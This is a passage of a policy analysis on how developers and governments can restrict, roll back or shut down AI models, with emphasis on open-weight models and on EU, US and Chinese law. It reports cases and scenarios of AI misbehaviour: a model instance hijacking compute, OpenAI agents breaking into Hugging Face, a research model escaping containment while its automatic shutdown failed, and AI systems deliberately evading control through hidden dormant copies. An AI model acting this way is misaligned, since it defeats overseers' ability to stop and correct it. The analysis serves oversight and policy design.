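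During follow-up, the developer decides whether to restore the service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams would allow this only after extensive testing, ideally with outsiders involved. The developer also works out why its original assessment missed the problem, and may owe customers refunds or credits. Many service contracts guarantee that a system will be available for a minimum share of the time. The paper recommends an exception to this guarantee for emergencies, because it could otherwise pressure the developer to restore a dangerous model.

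China has a similar procedure. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that the country's emergency law divides the response to any disaster into prevention, early warning, rescue and reconstruction. A national standards committee applied these phases to generative AI services in guidelines it updated in September 2025. Both procedures draw on older emergency planning, so their similarity is not evidence that they work for AI.

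### Who may stop the model

O'Brien, Ee and Williams discuss how far to automate decisions to restrict or withdraw a model and how many people should be able to make them, but do not recommend a particular division of authority. Automation helps when people would be too slow. In 2012 a fault in the trading software of Knight Capital, a financial firm, cost it $440 million in less than an hour. But an automatic system that reacts to false alarms will needlessly withdraw a model from thousands of customers. The three therefore suggest letting mild corrections, such as filtering answers, trigger easily and setting a much higher threshold for shutdown.

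Many people can also have the authority to stop a model. At Toyota, any worker on the production line could pull a cord to stop the line. Spreading authority this way makes people less likely to miss a danger but more likely to stop the model by mistake.

Another of the paper's scenarios combines the two approaches. In the middle of the night, one instance of a model starts hijacking requests meant for other instances so it can get more computing power. When the share of answers that customers mark as unsatisfactory passes a preset limit of 3%, the system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential users. The chief executive is asleep, so the head of the security team follows the response plan and shuts the model down completely. The company then decides not to roll back to an earlier version until it knows whether that version has the same flaw.

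Even a good plan depends on the judgement of whoever receives the alert. The OpenAI staff on call on 27 June 2026 could have stopped the suspicious evaluation, but decided to let it continue.

### What people mean by shutdown

"Shutdown" can refer to several different acts. Halting training prevents a developer from making a model more capable, but versions already released keep running. Ending a service cuts off a hosted model's users, but the developer still has the weights and can start the service again. Removing a model permanently requires deleting every copy of its weights.

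A developer that has kept the weights on its own computers can restrict, roll back or shut down the model, provided it also deals with the backup copies. Once the weights are public, it can only halt training and close its own service.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on the safety of very expensive AI models, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. The bill defined this as stopping the training of a covered model, the operation of "a covered model controlled by a developer" and the operation of "all covered model derivatives controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the requirement would not have covered copies that outsiders ran on their own computers. A company could have published its weights and still complied by being able to switch off its own machines.

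This was a sensible limit, because requiring developers to switch off other people's copies would in effect have banned publishing the weights. But it also meant the shutdown duty offered the least protection where a mistake would be hardest to correct. For open-weight models, the bill relied more on its separate rule against releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. Later laws on recalling AI models raise the same question of whose copies they cover.

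Removing every copy would be harder still if the model resisted. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers how people could respond to AI systems outside anyone's control. To contain such a system, they would cut off what it needs to run, including data centres, networks and electricity. They would then have to find any dormant copies before restoring these services, or the system might start again.

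Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidents from deliberate resistance. If many AI agents set off an unintended spiral, an automatic circuit-breaker may be enough, like the rules that halt trading when share prices crash. An AI system that deliberately evades control would adapt to a fixed response, so officials would need a planned series of increasingly drastic measures. The most drastic include shutting down power supplies and accepting catastrophic side effects to prevent something worse. Shutting down a model could therefore require action that no developer could take alone. No such disaster has ever happened, and nobody knows whether these plans would work.

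### The GPT-4o rollback

Rolling back a model is much easier when the developer hosts it and has a better version to return to, as OpenAI did when it reversed an update to GPT-4o in 2025. OpenAI finished rolling out the update in ChatGPT on 25 April. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that outside evaluators also found that it encouraged self-harm.

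OpenAI reports that it changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April, which quickly reduced the problem. On 28 April it began returning users to the earlier version, which took about a day because the company wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty version had therefore been fully available for about four days.

This rollback was easy because the flaw was obvious to ordinary users, the earlier version was only slightly older, and few customers could have built anything that depended on the update. If a model had been writing code with subtle security holes, people might have taken months to notice, and customers would still have had the faulty code after the rollback. OpenAI could not take back advice that people had already followed, but it did stop the model from giving more such advice. It could not have done that for every user of an open-weight model such as gpt-oss-120b.

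### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

In 2026 OpenAI also had to stop unreleased models. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools with possible internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way of running code, then checked the jobs one by one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, also disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned run stayed on hold longer, while smaller experiments continued so that the company could test its safeguards.

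Under a rule in the August announcement, the monitoring system alerts the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so being unsure is no longer a reason to let it continue.

A month later, the procedure did not work as planned. On 20 September, an internal research model that was supposed to be offline contacted an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. If the 30-minute rule applied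 to this alert, staff took about five times as long as it allowed.

OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It added two independent layers of protection against internet access, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a report on OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company also decided to begin a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. Its public products continued without interruption, and it launched its dots agents during the pause.

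In November OpenAI described a central halt system, Control Room, which tracks research jobs such as training and evaluation. When the monitoring system or a staff member triggers a stop, Control Room marks the job as stopped. The next time the job requests output from a model, the computers running the model check the job's permission and refuse the request. The stop can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because these computers store permissions briefly before checking them again. OpenAI is trying to remove this delay, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026).

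Control Room works even if a researcher forgot to build a stop function into a program. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, the computers refuse all requests from the jobs it covers. This is a good design for research, where an unnecessary stop mainly wastes time and money. It would be harder to justify for a public service that hospitals rely on, because one fault could cut off every hospital using it. OpenAI uses separate arrangements to take down its public services.

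The 35 seconds start only when a person or program orders the stop. If the September alert had triggered such a system automatically, the run would have ended within about 16 minutes. A faster halt would have made almost no difference if staff had still spent two and a half hours deciding.

OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a mathematical problem. If each took one action every ten seconds, they would take another 35,000 actions in the 35 seconds before a halt took effect. A program that an agent had already started on another computer could also keep running after the model stopped.

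### Why companies hesitate

A company that withdraws a model loses sales while it is offline, and some customers may switch permanently to a competitor. Others may sue if the contract did not clearly allow the withdrawal. O'Brien, Ee and Williams point out that Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, but neither had been available long enough for many businesses to depend on it. They worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that thousands of other products rely on.

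Suppose a developer finds signs of a flaw that, if real, would do $50 million of harm a day. Withdrawing the model would stop the harm but cost the company $2 million a day and its customers $1 million. For society as a whole, withdrawal is worthwhile once the chance that the flaw is real exceeds 3/50, or 6%. But if the company expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, through lawsuits and lost trust, it would weigh its $2 million loss against $10 million and wait until the chance reached 20%.

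If the company could move customers to an older model and lose only $0.5 million a day, it would act at 5%, slightly earlier than society needs. A tested fallback can therefore speed up a shutdown as much as a stricter rule can. Making the company pay for more of the harm would also help, but only if people could trace the harm to its model.

Restarting can be difficult too. When AstraZeneca paused trials of its COVID-19 vaccine because a participant had fallen ill, it needed approval from regulators in five countries to resume one of them. A strict review before a model returns to service makes the restart safer, but it also gives managers a reason not to stop. OpenAI would extend such reviews to training. It wrote in September that it now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

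Competition makes it harder for a company to restrict or shut down a model. A company that stops alone may lose customers to less careful competitors. OpenAI said that its new security measures had caused great cost and delays to frontier research, and estimated that monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitored. When OpenAI announced the August pause, Anthropic argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may be true, but Anthropic would also benefit from saying so.

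If companies agreed to stop together, they would reduce this problem but could face antitrust claims. In September, TechSpot reported that a call by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development, backed by OpenAI's chief executive, had helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit. O'Brien, Ee and Williams recommend that companies share safety information with each other only where antitrust law allows it.

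### The attempted recall of WizardLM-2

Microsoft tried to withdraw a set of public weights in April 2024 and had little competitive reason to delay. On 15 April, one of its research teams announced a family of language models called WizardLM-2 and put the weights of the largest and smallest versions on Hugging Face. The team took them down within about a day. It explained on social media that it had missed a toxicity test required for release, and promised to publish the models again after completing the test.

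Microsoft removed the official WizardLM-2 files, but other people had already downloaded them. The news site 404 Media reported that month that these people had put copies back online. Some users made compressed versions that ran on smaller computers, and hosting companies offered the largest model as a service. After the withdrawal, people could still get the model, often from the same platform under a different account name.

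The WizardLM-2 team had skipped a test rather than failed one, so the case is not evidence that the model was dangerous. People who shared the copies may reasonably have thought they were doing no harm, and Microsoft did not make every possible effort to recover the files. A developer that warned of a serious danger might get more cooperation from platforms and users, but attackers would also learn from the warning which model to look for.

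The episode shows how little time a developer has to recover a released model. GLM-5.3 was downloaded 410,000 times in a month, or roughly 570 times an hour, and interest in a new model is usually highest just after its release. Anyone with a copy can upload the model again, so a developer would have to notice a problem within hours to have much chance of recovering every copy. Many flaws take weeks or months to find.

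### What a recall can still achieve

Removing a model from its official page, or delisting it, still prevents some harm. People choosing a model from a platform's list no longer come across the official version, and programs that automatically download it from that address stop receiving it. In the earlier invented example of a flawed open-weight model, a takedown that ended 90% of use cut the expected harm from 12 units to 1.65, so an incomplete recall can be well worth the effort, especially for a model so large that most people use it through a hosting company. But harm falls that much only if platforms and hosting providers also remove copies that other people have uploaded.

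Delisting can also deprive careful users of the official documentation and the file fingerprints that let them check which version they have. A developer can avoid this by removing the weights but leaving the page up, with a warning and an explanation of the flaw.

Developers often cannot end the licence on a model whose weights they have released. Microsoft released the WizardLM-2 weights under Apache 2.0, which gives users an irrevocable right to copy and change the files. Most of the popular open-weight models have similarly permissive licences. Some companies write their own terms, such as Meta's licence for Llama 3, which lets Meta end the agreement with a user who breaks it and requires that user to delete the model. Meta still cannot recall the model from users who have followed the rules. A developer that wants to be able to recall a model for safety reasons would have to include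 that right in the licence before release, and businesses might hesitate to build on a model that they could lose at any time.

Even a licence with such a clause would mainly affect companies that obey contracts or have something to lose in court. It could give the developer grounds to demand that a platform remove copies, and give a hosting provider a reason to stop offering the model.

A corrected version is most useful when the flaw harms the people running the model. If a hidden weakness lets outsiders take over programs built on the model, most users will want the new weights, and the developer can help by clearly stating which older versions are affected. People who have made derivatives must apply the correction to their own models or start again from the new weights. If the flaw is that the model helps people carry out attacks, those who want this help will keep the old weights, and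 they can compare the two versions to learn what the developer changed.

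## How laws assign these duties when weights are public

Microsoft could not have recalled every copy of WizardLM-2 even if a law had ordered it to. Lawmakers who want developers to assess, monitor and withdraw their models therefore have to decide what to require of developers that publish weights and of the people who change or run the copies.

### The laws and bills

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever puts it on the European market, including by offering it for download. Every provider must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with what the Act calls systemic risk, meaning those that could cause large-scale harm across the EU, must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and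 protect the models against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can enforce these duties from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

In the United States, the states acted first. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of advanced models to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, according to Center Forward (2026). The law is aimed at catastrophic risk, which The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* summarises as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. An amendment in March 2026 brought it closely into line with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes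 an emerging consensus among state measures, including Illinois's SB 315, that developers should write and publish safety frameworks.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, December 2026) compares three major proposals before Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of it on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,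 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so if one passes, a developer may have to satisfy a federal regulator and several states before publishing weights. This is a marked change from earlier in the year. The Great American AI Act, a draft from the spring, would have blocked state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The first version of FRONTIER, from July, would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws (*Congress moves at tech pace*). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were still working in September on a bill that would override state AI laws.

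China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 interim measures, apply to organisations that offer AI services to the public in China. They put most duties on whoever runs the service, including a company that runs somebody else's open-weight model. China also has non-binding guidance, the AI Safety Governance Framework, which reached its third version in September 2026.

The table compares four of these regimes. The FRONTIER column describes the July text, because it deals with weights explicitly.

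| Question | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | FRONTIER, July text | China's 2023 measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses the risk? | The provider of a model with systemic risk | Large developers, under a framework they publish | Large developers, under a framework they publish | The service provider, if the service could influence public opinion |
| Who audits? | Outside evaluators, under a voluntary code; the Commission can also evaluate | Nobody has to; developers disclose their use of outside evaluators | An outside auditor every year; for the largest developers, also a licensed verifier | The authorities review the provider's filing |
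| Who monitors and reports? | The provider reports serious incidents | The developer, normally within 15 days | The developer, within 72 hours of learning of an incident | The service provider acts on illegal content and use, and reports them |
| Who can stop the model? | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall | The law creates no recall power | The Commerce Department can issue emergency orders | The authorities can suspend a service |
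| Do the duties cover public weights? | Yes, with a partial exemption for models without systemic risk | Yes | Yes, and publishing weights can require a new report | Mainly when somebody offers the model as a public service |
| Who is responsible for a derivative? | The modifier, after a large enough change | The modifier, if its own training passes the computing threshold | The text allows two readings | Whoever offers it to the public in China |

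### Open-source exemptions

The AI Act exempts developers of open-source models from only some of its duties. To qualify, they must publish the weights, the architecture and information on use under a free and open-source licence. They then don't have to keep the technical documentation for regulators or prepare the information for companies that build on the model, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so developers of frontier models have the same duties whether or not the weights are public.

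Some open-weight models also lack a suitable licence. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 exclude licences that restrict a model to research or set conditions for users above a certain size. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so it would not qualify.

This division of duties is reasonable. When a model's weights, architecture and instructions are public, a company building on it can learn much of what the documentation would have contained. Publication does not address systemic risk in the same way, because outsiders can learn how the model works but cannot withdraw it.

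The American laws exempt developers based on size rather than openness. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts a developer as large only if it earned more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. A laboratory that spent $2 billion on models it gave away, but earned only $40 million, would not have to write a safety framework or hire an auditor. It would still have to publish a report on each frontier model, but the report has to include risk assessments only if they were made under a framework, which this laboratory would not need to have. A revenue test protects small companies from heavy costs, but revenue is a poor measure of the risk from published weights, since a free model can be as dangerous as an expensive one.

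The bill's definition of a frontier model creates another gap. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the responsible official could raise this number but not lower it. Because developers need less computing power each year to reach a given ability, an open-weight model could match today's frontier models in a few years and still fall below the threshold.

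### Assessment and audit before publication

Laws can require a risk assessment of an open-weight model as easily as of a hosted one, but it is harder to make sure the developer assesses the right thing.

The July FRONTIER text comes close to doing this. It defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer makes a model available that calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk, and it lists releasing the weights as an example. A company that had hosted a model for six months would therefore have to publish a new report by the time it released the weights, including the results of any assessment under its framework. It could not rely on an earlier report written when filters and account checks were in place. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that the official in charge would have 180 days to set out which changes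 count as substantial.

But the text does not require developers to assume in this assessment that outsiders will retrain the model. A developer could write a framework that calls for testing only the version it publishes. The annual auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, so the auditor could report that it had complied. A verifier would also judge whether the framework was adequate, but only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Few companies that publish the weights of their best models are likely to be that large.

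The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, deals with retraining more directly. It is voluntary, and companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter promise safeguards that take account of how they release the model and withstand attacks, including attacks that train the model further. They also agree to have outside evaluators test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Meta, the most prominent American publisher of weights, refused to sign the Code in 2025, so it has to show compliance some other way.

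The SAFE AI Act would rely least on developers' own frameworks. Government evaluators would test models before companies deployed them internally or externally, and the models would have to meet government standards. For a model whose weights will be public, the evaluators would need to run an experiment like OpenAI's with gpt-oss, which takes much more time and computing power than sending test questions to a hosted model.

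There is also disagreement about what the assessment should count as new risk. In the July FRONTIER text, catastrophic risk includes a model's help with a weapon if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that the help is already public if an earlier open-weight model provides it. But another clause excludes information only when a similar version is accessible "from a source other than a foundation model", which seems to conflict with that reading. If other models count as public sources, each release makes the next one easier to approve. If they don't, a company might have to treat as dangerous an ability that anyone can already download.

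### Duties that continue after release

Laws can also require developers to report incidents after release, but the publisher of an open-weight model has no logs of how downloaded copies are used, so it can report only the incidents that others tell it about.

Under the July FRONTIER text, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. The deadline does not start until the developer learns about an incident, so the publisher of an open-weight model could comply without ever reporting anything.

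The text would partly make up for this by letting members of the public report incidents too. For open-weight models, most useful reports would probably come from victims, security companies and researchers. But the official in charge would have to review every report from a developer, while reviewing reports from the public would be optional. Requiring the regulator to follow up on credible outside reports would be a small change, and it would help most with the models whose developers know least.

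The EU Code mentions some monitoring methods that also work for downloaded copies, such as rewarding people who find flaws and searching public code repositories and forums. These methods can reveal a popular modified version with its refusals removed, but not private misuse.

Some duties end when a developer publishes the weights. The AI Act requires providers to protect models with systemic risk from theft, but the Code lets them stop once they have published or deleted the weights. The Code also exempts from this duty any model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. One open release can therefore lower the security required of several weaker models whose developers have not published them.

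Other duties may never end. The July FRONTIER text would require large developers to keep each full audit report for as long as a frontier model remains deployed, plus five years. Deployment clearly ends when a host switches a model off, but an open-weight model stays in use as long as anyone runs a copy, so the bill would need another end date, such as the day the developer removes the official files.

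### Orders to withdraw a model

The AI Act lets the Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine the provider if it doesn't. For AI systems, the Act defines recall as having them returned, taken out of service or disabled. A provider can't do this for copies that other people have downloaded, so it could fairly argue that the Commission should judge it by the steps it took rather than by how many copies remained. The power is still useful because the threat of a fine may make the provider test more carefully before it publishes the weights.

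American proposals raise the same problem. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reports that the July text of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict work on frontier models. The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Such an order can be completely effective if it is issued before the weights are published, but a day after publication it would reach only the developer's own computers. The regulator therefore needs notice before publication, because a report released on the same day as the weights comes too late.

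Whether a shutdown law lets developers publish weights depends on how it defines the system to be shut down. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran proposed the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). If "system" means the service the developer runs, a company can publish its weights and still comply, as long as it can close that service. If it means every copy of the model, no company could legally publish a covered model's weights. California's SB 1047 took the narrower approach by limiting shutdown to copies the developer controlled. Lawmakers who prefer the broader definition should say openly that they are forbidding publication, so that Congress can debate the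 ban.

### Who is responsible for a derivative

When someone modifies an open-weight model, a law can hold the original developer, the modifier or the company hosting the modified model responsible. The developer chose to publish the original, the modifier may have removed its safeguards, and the host may be the only one able to see how people use the modified model.

Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a developer that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if its own training used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer doesn't know the original figure and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. Cursor, for example, would have to compare the computing power it used to train Composer 2 with the amount used to train the original model. The new provider's duties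 are generally limited to its modification, so it doesn't have to document the original training.

This rule is easy to apply, and it exempts the many people who adapt models for a language or a hobby. But the amount of computing is a poor measure of how dangerous a change is. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens, and an attacker trains it further on 300 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, the amount O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. If each token takes about the same computing power to process, the attacker uses 0.002% of the original computing power and would need nearly 17,000 times as much to count as a provider. Removing a model's refusals usually takes even less, and merging two models takes almost no training.

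California's law has a similar effect. It counts a person as a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations. Someone who retrains a frontier model on a few rented machines therefore doesn't count as one.

The July FRONTIER text is less clear. It adds the computing power of the original training to that of any later fine-tuning to decide whether a model is a frontier model. Read literally, this could make a student a frontier developer for slightly changing an open-weight frontier model and sharing the result. The student would have to publish a report on the derivative or face penalties of up to $1 million a day. A narrower reading counts only the student's own computing, as in California. That reading is more sensible, but it leaves nobody responsible for assessing most derivatives, so the original developer would need to consider likely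 changes before publishing the weights.

The SAFE AI Act adds liability, which lets people claim compensation after they are harmed. Hashim and colleagues describe the bill as making developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would fit an agent that breaks into a website nobody told it to attack. It fits less well when a criminal deliberately uses a model to break in, because the model then does what its user intended. With public weights, a court would also have to decide whether a heavily modified model is still the original developer's. One possible rule would hold the developer responsible for changes it could reasonably have expected, such as the removal of refusals, but not for dangerous abilities that someone else spent millions of dollars adding.

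China's approach is simpler, because whoever offers a generative AI service to the public is responsible for what the service produces, even if another company trained the model. If the provider finds users breaking the law, it must warn them, restrict them or end their access. It must also keep records and report to the authorities. The provider can do this because it runs the service. The approach works for companies running derivative models in China but does little about people who use private copies or foreigners who download Chinese weights.

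### How drafters can handle duties nobody can perform

The simplest response is to exempt open-weight models from duties that depend on control after release, so that the law doesn't require developers to do the impossible. But if the law puts nothing in place of those duties, it gives developers an incentive to publish a model's weights to avoid the cost of monitoring it as a hosted service.

Lawmakers can remove this incentive by requiring more before publication. FRONTIER's requirement for a new report when a company releases weights is a start. A stronger rule would require tests of retrained versions, an outside review and a notice period long enough for the regulator to act. These requirements are expensive, so they should apply only to very capable models.

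Licensing goes further, because the developer can't publish until a regulator agrees. MONITOR would require such approval for releases of advanced models in general. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the Trump administration's existing arrangements with AI companies as a de facto licensing system. The administration had not published the framework behind it, so outsiders could not tell which models it covered. A regulator can suspend the licence for a hosted model but can't recall weights once they are published, so it could approve hosted access first and consider the weights separately after some months of use.

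Lawmakers could also forbid publishing the weights of models above some level of ability. The United States has no such ban, even for Chinese models. As of October 2026, the US government was relying on purchasing bans for its own agencies, technical defences and support for American competitors (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). One bill in Congress would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). A general ban would work against that policy by removing the American open models most able to compete.

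The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an antitrust safe harbour, which would protect companies from some legal risk if they meet certain conditions. Leading developers want legal protection so they can cooperate against security threats and distillation (training a model to copy a stronger one). In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Businesses could then plan around American models instead of waiting for occasional releases.

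The proposal offers companies antitrust protection, which they want, in return for releases that would benefit the public. This may work better than ordering them to publish, but the proposal's two conditions can conflict. If an evaluation finds that a model is too dangerous, the company can't release it on schedule, and the evaluators may come under pressure because the company's antitrust protection depends on the release. The schedule would need to let the company release a weaker substitute or delay the release without losing its protection.

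Another kind of safe harbour would protect developers from liability for harm if they followed approved procedures. This would encourage publication, but for public weights it could remove one of the few incentives developers still have after release. In a critique of one proposal for mandatory evaluations, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) relies on liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, to give the other duties consequences. It finds that turning this principle into a workable standard is the hardest part.

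Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. Suppose publishing a model creates a 1% chance of $10 billion in damage. The expected damage is $100 million, but a company with $500 million in assets would expect to lose at most $5 million, because it can't pay more than it has. Lawmakers could require such a company to carry insurance, if an insurer would offer it, or rely instead on checks before publication.

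### Whether publishing weights is speech

In the United States, a company could challenge a licensing requirement or ban on publishing weights under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Federal appeals courts have held that source code can be protected speech because programmers use it to express ideas. Weights are harder to classify because they are numbers that no one can read like a program, and most people download them to run a model. But researchers also publish weights to communicate results, and some discoveries about how models refuse requests came from studying them.

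Even if weights are speech, the government may regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that code was speech but upheld an order against distributing DVD-copying software, because the order targeted what the code did. The government could similarly argue that it restricts weights because they help people carry out attacks, not because of any ideas they express. It would still have to show that the restriction served an important interest and did not burden much more speech than necessary. A narrow rule for models that have shown a dangerous ability would be easier to defend than a rule for every model above a computing threshold.

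Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech but argues that any licensing system should still include First Amendment protections. This is prudent because without them, a court could strike down the whole system years after companies and regulators had come to depend on it.

The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about a state board that had to approve films before they were shown. The Court required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected speech, to delay it only briefly without going to court, and to allow a prompt court decision. Under the same rules, a regulator of weights would have to decide quickly and give reasons that a judge could review, and an unpublished framework would be difficult to defend.

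They would also conflict with careful testing, which can take months and can't prove that a model is harmless. A developer that has to prove safety may therefore never be able to publish, but if the government has to prove danger instead, it may have to approve a model it had too little time to test. One compromise would set a fixed testing period, after which the regulator would have to either approve the release or show a court specific evidence of danger. Judges could hear details of a possible weapon in private.

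Rules that only require companies to publish safety reports are less vulnerable to free-speech challenges, though not immune. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they moderated certain kinds of content, because it probably compelled speech. A report on test results is more factual than an explanation of a company's views on hate speech, so a requirement to publish one should be easier to defend.

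### Sovereignty and enforcement

Countries and companies that rely on open weights object that a ban would leave them dependent on a few hosts. In December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, saying that industries of all kinds benefit from them, including through lower costs (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). Software companies have an obvious interest in cheap models, but so do hospitals and small countries, which have a further reason to want their own copies. If a foreign host withdraws a model, by choice or on its government's orders, those without a copy can't do anything about it.

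A government can partly answer this objection by restricting only the most capable models, and it could also help public bodies obtain licensed copies to run on their own machines. Neither measure fully replaces public weights, because a licence depends on the continuing consent of the developer and its government. But a country that wants public weights because nobody can take them away has to accept that criminals there will also have permanent copies.

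The other common objection is that restrictions in one country achieve little if developers elsewhere continue to publish weights. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and the July FRONTIER text applies to developers operating in American interstate or foreign commerce. A Chinese laboratory might comply to keep its American customers, but one with no American business could ignore a fine of $1 million a day. The AI Act requires foreign providers of models with systemic risk to appoint a representative in the EU, but a company that sells nothing in Europe may not appoint one. *Where the Weight Lies* (2026) raises the question of whether a ban on open-weight models could be carried out.

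The answer depends partly on China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the Chinese government has not decided how to balance development and security. In a July 2026 speech, Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source but also for security and control, and China's 2023 measures require equal emphasis on development and security. Webster therefore disagrees with some observers who concluded from the speech that China would continue to publish model weights whatever the risks.

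In October, *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (Fedasiuk, 2026) predicted that China's most powerful models would probably not remain freely downloadable. Later that month, China proposed new export controls on AI. The Straits Times opinion piece *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) interprets the proposal as a sign that Beijing can cut off the supply of open models but is not doing so now. If China did restrict its best weights, an American limit would delay access to such models for longer. But start-ups and research institutes that had relied on Chinese models would have fewer alternatives, which would also strengthen their case against an American ban.

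Governments also need enough people to carry out the rules. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that requiring CAISI to evaluate models before release will be only as effective as the agency's capacity to keep up. It suggests that, because the United States has about five frontier laboratories, government evaluators could work faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. Open weights would add to the work because evaluators would also have to test retrained versions. A regulator could keep this manageable by thoroughly testing the few original models that exceed a capability threshold, and testing derivatives only when they are popular or appear to have gained a dangerous skill.

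## Who can still act once weights are public

Neither a regulator nor the developer can recall published weights, but most people still rely on suppliers to get an open-weight model and run it. They download the files from a platform, pay a company to run the model, rent computers or buy a product that contains it. Each of these suppliers sees part of what people do with the model and can refuse to serve them. Organisations that attackers might target can also protect themselves, whichever model an attacker uses.

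### Distribution platforms

Distribution platforms such as Hugging Face and ModelScope can track who uploads a model and how often people download it, but they can't track what people do with the files afterwards. CAISI used download counts to judge how widely Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model, had spread. In its first month, it had a tenth as many downloads as DeepSeek R1 had in the same period, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss.

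A hosting platform can remove a model, close the uploader's account, add a warning or make people apply for access. It can automatically block exact copies of a removed model by checking the fingerprints of new uploads. Compressing or retraining the model changes the fingerprint, so the platform has to catch altered copies by tracing which models were derived from the original, which is slower. People can also get around these controls by using another platform or sharing the files directly.

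If a platform removed every model whose refusals somebody had disabled, it would also harm lawful users, such as researchers who need those models to study refusals. Removing only models that people advertise for crime would do less damage, though uploaders could get around that rule by changing the description.

### Hosting providers and the size of the model

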